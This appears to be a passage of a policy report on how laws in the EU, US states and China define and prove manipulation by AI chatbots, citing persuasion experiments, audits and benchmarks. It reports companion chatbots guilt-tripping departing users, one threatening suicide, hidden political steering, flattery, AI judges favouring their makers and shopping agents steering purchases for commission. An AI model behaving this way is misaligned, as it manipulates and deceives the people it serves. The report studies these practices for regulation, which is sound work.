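The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were mostly open about their subject, since participants sat down to discuss a political statement. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally.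 Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of participants and the hidden persuasion about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

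The hidden persuasion was weak partly because it seldom happened. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot still raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in that group never encountered it. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention also contains much less argument than a full conversation.

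Susser and colleagues' definition applies to the hidden version, which had little effect, but not to the open one, which had a large effect. A law that required proof of both concealment and a substantial effect would probably have covered neither version.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the small effect. The participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and gave it no special training in persuasion. A company with a billion users might also care about a 1% shift in a close election. But a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. Even with this restrained chatbot, users were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

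### Chance in the product, manipulation in the relationship

A regulator can establish that a loot box involves chance by examining the product, because a 1% chance of a rare item is a feature of the software, whoever the buyer is. Manipulation also depends on the user. If a companion chatbot writes "Don't go yet", the message may keep a lonely 15-year-old awake but amuse a novelist who is testing dialogue, and an inspector who saw only the words could not distinguish the two cases.

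The contrast is only partial. The Dutch appeal over FIFA packs depended on how most players used them, and whether a digital footballer counted as a prize could depend on what other players would pay for him. Some elements of manipulation are also visible in the product. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could send it the same questions over time and look for changes. Some cases are obvious without an audit, as in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

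It would be hard to write an element-based test for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no fixed list of conditions can define it. He treats it as a cluster of features, such as getting into someone's head, exploiting their weaknesses and acting without transparency, none of which is always present. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition is possible, but thinks lawmakers need only an approximate one that covers the forms they have good reason to regulate.

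## How AI rules define manipulation, element by element

Although Cohen doubts that a fixed list of conditions can define manipulation, EU legislators wrote one into the AI Act. Article 5 bans certain AI practices, and its first two entries cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. American states and China have mostly regulated chatbots by naming specific behaviour, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require an off switch.

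On 4 February 2025, the European Commission adopted guidelines on the bans. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they are non-binding, so a court could read the Act differently. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments that add a ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. The amendments do not change the wording of the two manipulation clauses.

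### The five elements of Article 5(1)(a)

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies from marketing or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
- The distortion works by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision.
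- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

This is an element-based test like the ones in gambling law, but it has five elements instead of three, so on paper a company has more ways to fall outside it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the final text is still broader than the Commission's first proposal. That 2021 proposal named only subliminal techniques and did not cover financial harm.

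A companion chatbot that answers "goodnight" by saying how lonely it will be is a good test of the clause, because most people would call the reply manipulative but few would call it seriously harmful.

### Technique

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques give people false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques, the remaining category, are the hardest to define. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes both of the Act's bans as concerned with covert influence. But recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, also mentions techniques that people notice and still cannot control or resist. So the fact that the user can see the plea does not by itself make it lawful. An authority would have to argue that she could not resist it, which is hard when she can close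 the app.

Under the Commission's guidelines, "purposefully" does not require a human intention to deceive, only that the AI system use the banned techniques, according to DLA Piper (2025). On that reading, the ban could cover a chatbot that learned to flatter from its users' ratings, which philosophical definitions based on intent would exclude. This reading is sensible for software that picks up habits nobody planned. But "purposefully" seems to require a person who meant to manipulate, so a company could still argue in court that the Commission's reading gives the word no effect.

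A company could avoid this element by making the influence open. DLA Piper notes that a visible label on a deepfake reduces the risk of deception. Similarly, the companion's developer could have the character say that it is an AI and does not get lonely, and then ask the user to stay anyway. This would remove the false belief, although some users would still feel guilty about leaving. The Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that this duty applies in addition to the ban on manipulation, which is much narrower.

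### Objective or effect

The authority needs to show only the aim or the effect. A company can't defend itself by keeping its aims out of its design documents, because the effect on users would be enough. A company that set out to distort people's behaviour also seems to be in breach even if it had little success.

The next words of the clause, "thereby causing them to take a decision", narrow this by suggesting that somebody must actually have decided differently. In the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues, the researchers had the objective but could hardly point to a changed decision. The clause accepts harm that is only "reasonably likely", but it does not use those words for the decision.

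The Commission's guidelines may close this gap. DLA Piper reports that they interpret material distortion using EU consumer law, under which a practice is unfair if it is likely to change a decision. If the courts accept this interpretation, an authority could act against a feature before it had changed anyone's decision.

This element is difficult to design around without giving up the benefit. The developer could stop using conversation length as a training target, which would weaken the evidence of an objective. But the developer would have little reason to keep the plea unless it still kept people talking, in which case the effect would remain.

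### Impaired judgement and a changed decision

The phrase "appreciably impairing" comes almost word for word from the 2005 consumer directive. If a user's judgement is intact, the company has not broken this rule, even if she later regrets her choice. An assistant that recommends a mattress and hides a payment from the maker impairs the user's judgement because it leaves out a fact she would have used. The company could avoid meeting this element by showing the payment next to the recommendation. Disclosing it only in the terms of use would help less, because she would not see it while choosing.

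The most persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested are harder to classify as manipulative. True claims leave a user better informed, so it is difficult to argue that they impair her ability to decide. The argument is stronger for the chatbots' false claims. A developer that improved accuracy could keep most of the persuasive power and probably fall outside the definition of manipulation.

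The AI Act is broader than consumer law in that it refers to "a decision" of any kind, so it could cover a vote, a break with a friend or a choice to stop taking medicine. Staying in a conversation should count as well, but a company could reply that this user often stays up late and would have done so without the plea. The company could also spread the pressure over many small messages, none of which changes a decision by itself. An authority would then have to assess the whole relationship, just as EA persuaded the Dutch judges to assess the whole football game, though here the wider assessment would help the user.

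### Significant harm

Few cases are likely to meet the final element, significant harm. DLA Piper reports that the Commission considers AI applications that are not reasonably likely to cause such harm "in principle outside the scope" of the prohibitions. Staying up late once is not significant harm, and neither is paying €50 more for a mattress than an equally good one costs.

However, recital 29 covers harm that accumulates over time. If the plea keeps a user talking for an extra 15 minutes every night, she loses about 91 hours of sleep in a year. An authority might find damage to her health over that year that it would not find by looking at a single message.

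Losses can also add up across people. If an assistant steers a million buyers to a mattress that costs €50 too much, they lose €50 million in total, but nobody loses enough to complain. Article 5(1)(a) mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", so an authority could argue that the total counts, though a court might still find the harm trivial because each loss is small.

A company can avoid the ban by reducing the harm to below the level that counts as significant, even if only just below. It could cap spending, stop the pleas after 11 p.m. or switch them off for users who mention self-harm. The loot-box redesigns, by contrast, removed a legal element without reducing the harm.

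Because of this element, the Act does not cover much ordinary manipulation. The legislators may have wanted that, since the ban carries fines of up to 7% of turnover and consumer law still applies to the smaller cases. The Commission accepts that dark patterns can be manipulative or deceptive techniques, but one that tricks someone into a €5 subscription is a matter for consumer authorities.

### The exclusion of lawful persuasion

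The Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". According to DLA Piper, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as the system explains its objectives and how it works. The law firm Wiggin lists other considerations, including whether the system's design undermines autonomy, whether the system complies with other laws and whether the user consented.

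Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission regards using AI to personalise advertisements as "not inherently manipulative". But advertisers must not use manipulative techniques that undermine autonomy or exploit vulnerabilities, and complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, should reduce the risk of doing so. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that companies can cite compliance with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act as evidence that they comply with the AI Act.

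The exclusion protects open political persuasion, which worked far better than hidden persuasion in the stealth experiment. A campaign group that announced its chatbot's purpose would probably be persuading people lawfully. That seems right, because people who know a chatbot's political purpose can discount what it tells them.

Consent is a less convincing ground. A companion app could state in its terms that the character "may express feelings to encourage conversation" and have the user click to accept. An Austrian appeal court has already relied on similar terms in a case about football packs. Anyone applying the AI Act should give more weight to what the user understands while the chatbot is pleading with her than to what she accepted when she signed up.

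### Exploiting vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b)

The second ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The system's objective or effect must again be to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But the authority does not have to find that the system used a manipulative technique, impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision or led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A chatbot could therefore break this rule even if everything it tells a child is true.

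One example in the Commission's guidelines is close to a loot box. A game uses AI to study individual children and give them personalised, unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively. It does not matter whether the child pays or can sell what she wins, so two of the three elements of gambling are not required. Chance remains as a way of exploiting the child, but the authority does not have to prove it. The authority must instead prove significant harm, which is much harder to establish than a random draw.

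Loneliness fits the clause badly. It is neither an age nor a disability, and recital 29's examples of the third category are people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. A lawyer could call loneliness a social situation, but these examples suggest lasting disadvantage, so a man who is lonely after a divorce would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a). Lonely people, who are the most likely to want a companion chatbot, would therefore get the weaker of the two protections unless they are also young, old, disabled or poor.

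A company could try to avoid this rule by using age checks to keep minors out, which would protect them if the checks worked. It could also stop using data about age, debt or disability, treat everyone alike, and argue that it exploits nobody in particular. That argument is weak if the effect on children is obvious, because the clause covers effects as well as objectives.

### The clause that California dropped

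California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. The system must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots and video game characters that talk only about the game.

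The bill Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 contained a rule taken almost directly from the loot-box debate. Operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving "rewards to a user at unpredictable intervals" or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from "encouraging increased engagement". Legislators removed the rule before passing the bill.

The clause would have covered the chat app that sends a new picture of its character at random moments. Unlike gambling law, it did not require a payment or a prize that could be sold. Its weakness was the word "rewards", because a chatbot's reward may be a compliment, which is harder to identify than a slot machine's reward. Language models vary their replies to the same message, so nearly every compliment from a chatbot arrives at an unpredictable interval. The second half of the clause was even broader,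 since a maths tutor that suggests one more exercise is also encouraging engagement.

The law that remains consists mostly of notices and safety procedures. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind her at least every three hours to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

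SB 243 as passed does not prohibit the plea at bedtime. Its duty to remind minors also depends on what the operator knows about its users' ages, so an operator that never learns them has little to do under that duty.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of several harms, including encouraging self-harm and putting agreement with a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. Newsom objected that the restrictions were so broad they might amount to a ban on minors using these products. His worry was reasonable, because no developer can show that a language model is incapable of flattery.

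### New York's definition

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is easier to avoid by redesigning the product, because its definition covers only systems that do three things. The system must remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keep up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. An operator could design its character never to ask how the user is feeling unless she brings it up first, then argue that the law no longer applied. The character could still remember her birthday, discuss her divorce and beg her not to log off.

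Companies have little incentive to avoid the definition, because the duties are light. Operators must have a protocol for handling signs of suicidal thoughts and must tell users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Avoiding the definition would take a company more effort than displaying the notice. If the legislature later added expensive duties to the same definition, companies would have more reason to avoid it.

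JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, defines a companion chatbot as one that a company designs and markets for emotional support. It argues, however, that lawmakers should not separate these products from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the same technology and design features cause the risks in both. It cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Many of them presumably use general assistants such as ChatGPT. A law that depends on marketing would not cover them, and a company could avoid it by changing its advertising.

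### The 2026 state laws

American legislators introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, JCOTS reports. Ten of those laws contain specific provisions for minors. One reason is that a White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

Washington's law, HB 2225, comes closest to a definition of manipulation. From 1 January 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. The law describes these as techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Its examples include simulating loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to leave, prompting her to come back for companionship, praising her excessively to foster attachment, and asking her to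 buy something to keep the relationship going.

The list includes the plea at bedtime, and its item on prompts to return would cover the same plea sent as a notification ten minutes later. An authority does not have to show that the child stayed up or suffered harm. It can also use the general description against an unlisted technique. This combination of a standard and a list resembles the dark-pattern rules in the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

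A developer could avoid Washington's rule by removing the emotional relationship. A homework assistant that keeps a child talking with an endless supply of quizzes may be just as hard to stop using, but it doesn't simulate attachment. People will also argue over what counts as "excessive." A developer whose chatbot warmly praises a child's drawing four times instead of ten could argue that a good teacher would do the same.

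Nebraska and Idaho brought back a narrower version of the clause that California dropped. Their laws prohibit operators from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with the intent of increasing engagement. Points are easier to identify than compliments because an inspector can look for a points system in the software. A random picture of the character might count as a similar reward, but a random burst of affection probably would not. Unlike the AI Act, these laws require intent. Operators could still award points on a fixed schedule, which would at least remove the unpredictability that makes these rewards resemble a slot machine.

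The evidence behind all these laws is thin. JCOTS finds little scientific support so far for general causal links between particular design features and emotional harm, partly because the products are so new. It still recommends legislation because, in its account, voluntary commitments by social media companies mostly failed, and waiting for proof delayed action while the harm continued. It also advises lawmakers to regulate design features rather than content. This is easier with a streak counter than with a plea, because a plea consists entirely of words, and an American company could defend it as speech.

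### China's rules on human-like AI

China has separate rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025. It issued the final Interim Measures with four other agencies in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

The Measures prohibit providers from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The EU's similar rule, Article 5(1)(a), compares the user's decision with the one she would have made without the influence. The Chinese rule instead requires an official to judge whether the decision was reasonable, which gives the state more room to impose its own view of how people should live. The Chinese rule is also easier to apply, because nobody has to work out what the user would have done otherwise.

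Other provisions are more concrete. Providers must let users leave easily and without obstruction, and must send a reminder to anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break. They may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives. The 2025 draft also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence.

If the exit button still works, a provider could argue that a plea does not "obstruct" the user. It could also cut five sad messages to one and say that the character was only being polite. A virtual partner is easier to recognise, but a provider could relabel the character as a friend or a mentor without changing how it behaves. Chinese game publishers got round the rules on paid draws in much the same way.

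### Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act and the proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission presented in September 2026, would be the first EU laws with "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users switch off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Stanciuc describes these as "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". The features include autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions, and the Commission could add to the list later.

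The AI entry seems to be aimed at companions. According to a summary of press reports by Cailianshe (2026), a Chinese financial news service, the leaked draft covers AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong interaction. That description fits the plea. Under Article 17, an authority would have to show only that the feature belongs to the category and that the user could not turn it off. It would not have to prove deception, a changed decision or harm.

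The phrase "reasonably foreseen" makes the category difficult to escape. A developer that knows from its own data that a feature keeps some users up all night could not plead good intentions. It could stop prolonging conversations, for instance by having the character say goodnight and stop, which is what the proposal is meant to achieve. But it is more likely to keep the feature and add the switch.

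The off switch works better for some features than for others. A user who turns off autoplay can still watch the videos, but turning off a simulated relationship removes what she came for, so a user attached to a companion has a strong reason to leave it on. The proposal would help her more if the developer had to offer separate switches, so that she could keep the character and turn off its pleas.

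### Why the features would stay on by default

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off such features by default for everyone. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* reports that disabling them by default was among the options in early 2025. Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) explains that the impact assessment rejected this option, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

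At the launch, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a different reason. She said addictive design can harm adults too, but many of them like features such as streaks for exercise or language learning. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that Virkkunen wants the off switch to be "very visible". The proposed KIDS Act would ban addictive features for children.

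Domínguez de Olazábal's employer, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. She argues that people may enjoy a service without wanting a company to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intended. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are not typical consumers, so it is weak evidence of public opinion.

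The effect of defaults is a stronger argument. Suppose that only one user in five changes a setting. If the features start on, 80% of users keep them, and if they start off, only 20% turn them on, even though users may want the same thing in both cases. This assumption is plausible, given how few British parents set technical spending limits.

Critics also fear a new version of the cookie banner. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the proposal for the Greens in Parliament, expects people to face a list of addictive features to accept or reject whenever they open a site. Domínguez de Olazábal predicts that companies would make the controls annoying and then blame the law. An opt-in rule could produce just as many pop-ups, though, because companies would ask users to turn the features on, so a default only helps if the law also stops companies from asking repeatedly.

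EDRi also warns that some features under Article 17 might already break the proposed ban on manipulative interfaces, and that a company could cite its off switch as a defence. For example, if a chatbot pleads with a user to stay by telling her it will suffer when she leaves, a setting three menus away does not make the claim true. Parliament could settle this by adding a sentence stating that an off switch does not make an otherwise unfair practice lawful.

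Virkkunen's example and EDRi's objection concern different features, so the proposal need not treat them alike. Many people who know what a streak is for find it useful, but very few would choose to have software make them feel guilty at bedtime. The Commission or Parliament could leave streaks on and either turn simulated distress off by default or put it on the blacklist.

### Shopping agents

Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act concern software that buys things for consumers. Dolejš (2026), in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the proposal defines an automated system as software that can decide and act with legal effects without human intervention. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so it may also cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. The rules would apply even if the user approved each purchase,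 so a company could not avoid them by adding a confirmation button.

The consumer would have to choose how much freedom to give an agent when she first used it. She could approve every contract herself, approve only some kinds based on her own criteria, such as a maximum price, or let the agent buy without asking. She could change her choice at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show her the price and the seller's identity.

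These controls limit what an agent may do, but not whose interests it serves. Suppose a user sets a limit of €800 for a mattress. The agent finds two equally good ones at €600 and €790, and its developer earns a 10% commission on either. If the agent buys the more expensive one, the developer earns €79 instead of €60 and the user pays an extra €190, even though the agent has stayed within her limit. If she had asked to approve each contract, the agent might have shown her only the €790 mattress.

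Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück whose work the impact assessment cites, says a separate information duty aims to stop agents from becoming "double agents". That duty matters more in this example than the price limit. Sibony and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the proposal would protect consumers well on some subjects, including AI agents.

An assistant that recommends a mattress and links to the shop, but leaves the purchase to the user, may fall outside Articles 26 and 27 because it takes no action with legal effects. A developer could remove the buying function and still earn the commission. Protecting users would then depend on consumer law's rules on hidden advertising.

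### The rules side by side

| Rule | Elements | Who is protected | Must harm be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique; objective or effect of distorting behaviour; impaired judgement; changed decision; significant harm | Everyone | Yes, significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploited vulnerability; objective or effect of distorting behaviour; significant harm | People vulnerable because of age, disability or social or economic situation | Yes, as above |
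| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbot; missing notice, break reminder or safety protocol | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | No for the duties; a person who sues must have suffered an injury |
| New York, AI companion law | Memory of past conversations; unsolicited emotional questions; personal dialogue; missing notice or safety protocol | All users | No |
| Washington, HB 2225 (manipulation rule, from January 2027) | Companion chatbot; technique that starts or prolongs an emotional relationship | Minors | No |
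| Nebraska and Idaho, 2026 laws (rewards rule) | Points or similar rewards; unpredictable intervals; intent to increase engagement | Minors | No |
| China, Interim Measures | Human-like emotional service; emotional manipulation, obstructed exit or other listed conduct | All users, with extra rules for minors | Depends on the provision; obstructing a user's exit is enough |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Feature designed or reasonably foreseen to encourage compulsive use; no way to switch it off | All consumers; the proposed KIDS Act would ban such features for children | No |
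| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Software that can make contracts for a consumer; missing controls or information | Consumers who use shopping agents | No |

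## Proving that an AI product manipulates

Xiao could show that a game sold loot boxes by playing it, and anyone else who played it would probably have found them too. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and the reply depends on the user, what she said earlier and the version of the model the company is running that day. An inspector who says goodnight to a companion chatbot and gets a polite goodnight back has learned little about the replies a lonely user gets after three months.

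Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a chatbot answers 1% of goodbyes with a plea to stay, an inspector would have to say goodbye 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one plea. If a million people say goodbye to the chatbot every evening, 10,000 of them get one. Seeing a plea would prove only that it occurs, and a rule such as the AI Act's manipulation ban also requires evidence of its effect on users and the harm it does.

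### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) directly tested chatbots' pleas for departing users to stay. It first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In logs from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations.

They then tested six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each final reply was manipulative. They counted a reply as manipulative if it made the user feel she was leaving too soon, implied that the character would suffer, or ignored the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5%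 on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none.

Including Flourish would lower the paper's headline average from 37% to 31%. The differences between apps are more useful to a regulator than either average, because a company can hardly argue that pleas are unavoidable if a competitor's product doesn't use them.

A defence lawyer would use the audit's limits against it. A model played the user, so no real person was trying to end a conversation. The conversations were very short, and the researchers set their own definition of manipulative, although the two readers almost always agreed. With only 200 goodbyes per app, the true rate for Character.AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 33%. Users also write many of the characters on these apps, so a company could blame a clingy reply on the user who wrote the character.

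### What the pleas did to users

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion they had built, then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six fixed replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

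| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for her and needs her | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before she goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs her arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

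All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, but not because they were enjoying it. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to send more messages in response to all five. Many people stayed out of politeness. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after the plea, the user said again that they wanted to leave.

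The teaser was the most effective reply and annoyed people least, so a regulator that waits for complaints would probably hear about the arm-grabbing and miss the teaser. But the teaser held people for only 82 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye, which may count as a changed decision under the AI Act but is far less than significant harm. The experiment also used people who had no existing relationship with the chatbot. Extending the first conversation from five minutes to 15 did not change the teaser's effect, but neither length resembles a relationship of several months.

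### Whole apps and long relationships

Some manipulation is in the buttons and menus around the conversation, where an audit is much more like a loot-box count. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded scripted sessions with five companion apps in November 2025, before and after paying for a subscription. Two researchers independently marked up the later sessions for each app. They found 276 dark patterns in all, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Linky, one of the five apps, sells random draws of cards of varying rarity for in-app currency, so a loot-box inspector could examine those draws with the usual methods.

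The two researchers disagreed about 12% of the dark patterns that fitted no established category, compared with 6% on average. They mostly disagreed about degree, such as when an ordinary advertisement becomes manipulative, and two inspectors applying a legal definition would probably disagree about the same cases. When the researchers told the characters they were leaving for good, the one on Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!" Rauh and colleagues do not treat this single message as a measurement.

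Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied much longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared excerpts from their chats. The companions asked users to take care of them and pressed users to keep talking. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

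Unlike the audit of goodbyes, this study used real conversations. However, the researchers recruited some participants by contacting people who had already posted about their companions online, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The study can show that a companion produced a suicide threat, but not how many users this happens to.

### Benchmarks and their judges

A benchmark puts the same prompts to many models and scores the answers, which makes products easier to compare. For *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues wrote 660 prompts in six categories: favouring the developer's own products, fostering a false friendship, flattery, claiming to be human, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it. They tested 14 models and found the targeted behaviour in 48% of the answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Changes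 of meaning were the most common, at 79%, and flattery the least, at 13%.

The researchers designed the prompts to provoke manipulation, so the 48% is not the share of ordinary conversations that contain it. The category labels can also mislead. "User retention" measures whether a reply presents the chatbot as a friend, not whether anybody stayed longer. The models are old now, and the researchers could not test them with the hidden instructions that companies add in their own apps. Those instructions may be the only reason a companion chatbot pleads with a user.

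Having people read all 9,240 answers would have been expensive, so three AI models judged each one and human experts reviewed samples. Google's judge was more lenient than the other two when Google's models favoured Google. Using three judges reduces this problem, but a company could still challenge a fine that rested on a competitor's model. A regulator would need to publish its AI judge's error rate, measured against human readers, much as police forces have to show that their speed cameras are accurate.

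### Testing people instead of replies

Benchmarks examine only what a model writes, but Google DeepMind researchers also measured what people did next. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques with one group. With another, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign.

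In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked for one, and 8.8% did when they had not. A developer therefore can't rely on having told its model to be honest. But more manipulation often didn't produce more influence. Both versions of the model beat the cards in policy and finance, usually by about the same amount. Appeals to guilt and fear, two of the most common techniques, were associated with smaller changes in belief, and making people doubt their surroundings with larger ones. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt more often when people were already resisting.

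This complicates the case against the bedtime plea. An appeal to guilt may do little to change someone's opinion about farm subsidies and still keep her in a chat for another half-minute, as De Freitas and colleagues found. An authority would therefore need evidence about the decision at issue. It might also need evidence from its own country, since the Indian results differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship or romance.

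Their experiments could not have met the AI Act's harm requirement, because researchers may not ethically cause significant harm. They measured small losses instead. An authority that has to show significant harm must therefore either argue from small laboratory effects or find people whom the product has already hurt.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a design that an authority could adapt. Participants plan a trip and then research a work presentation with a chatbot, which tries to steer them at ten fixed points. After each attempt they make a choice, such as accepting or declining a suggestion. GPT-4o words the rest of the conversation freely, so the chat feels natural while every participant faces the same ten attempts. If an authority used the suspect product's own wording and gave a comparison group neutral replies, it could measure how many choices the steering changed.

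### What company records could show

The company often has better evidence than any outsider. Many companies run A/B tests, in which they give two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare how the groups behave. If a company had tested the plea this way, it would already know the effect that an authority was struggling to prove.

| Record | What it could show | Weakness as evidence |
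|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | Whether users who got the plea stayed longer | The company may never have tested the plea by itself |
| Training objectives | Whether the company rewarded the model for long conversations | They do not explain any single reply |
| Retention targets | Whether managers wanted longer or more frequent sessions | Nearly every business wants customers to return |
| Instructions to the model | Whether staff told characters to resist goodbyes | Users may have written some of them |
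| Chat logs | How often real users got the plea, and which users | They contain intimate conversations |

The main advantage of these records is their scale. Suppose people spend an average of an hour a day with a companion, with a standard deviation of an hour, and a plea adds one minute. A test would need about 56,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No regulator could recruit that many. The test would involve less than 1% of Character.AI's users, who numbered more than 20 million a month according to Kentucky's lawsuit against the company (described in Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026).

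Records could also help to show whether developers wrote the plea into the instructions or it emerged from training, a question De Freitas and colleagues leave open. The answer matters under laws that require intent, such as those of Nebraska and Idaho on unpredictable rewards. Records are less helpful if a company has stopped running tests because its lawyers warned that the results could appear in court. A legislator could require companies to test any feature that operates when a user tries to leave. The law could also make them keep old model versions and instructions for several years, because the model that wrote the message may otherwise no longer exist by the time a case reaches court.

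### Who can demand the records

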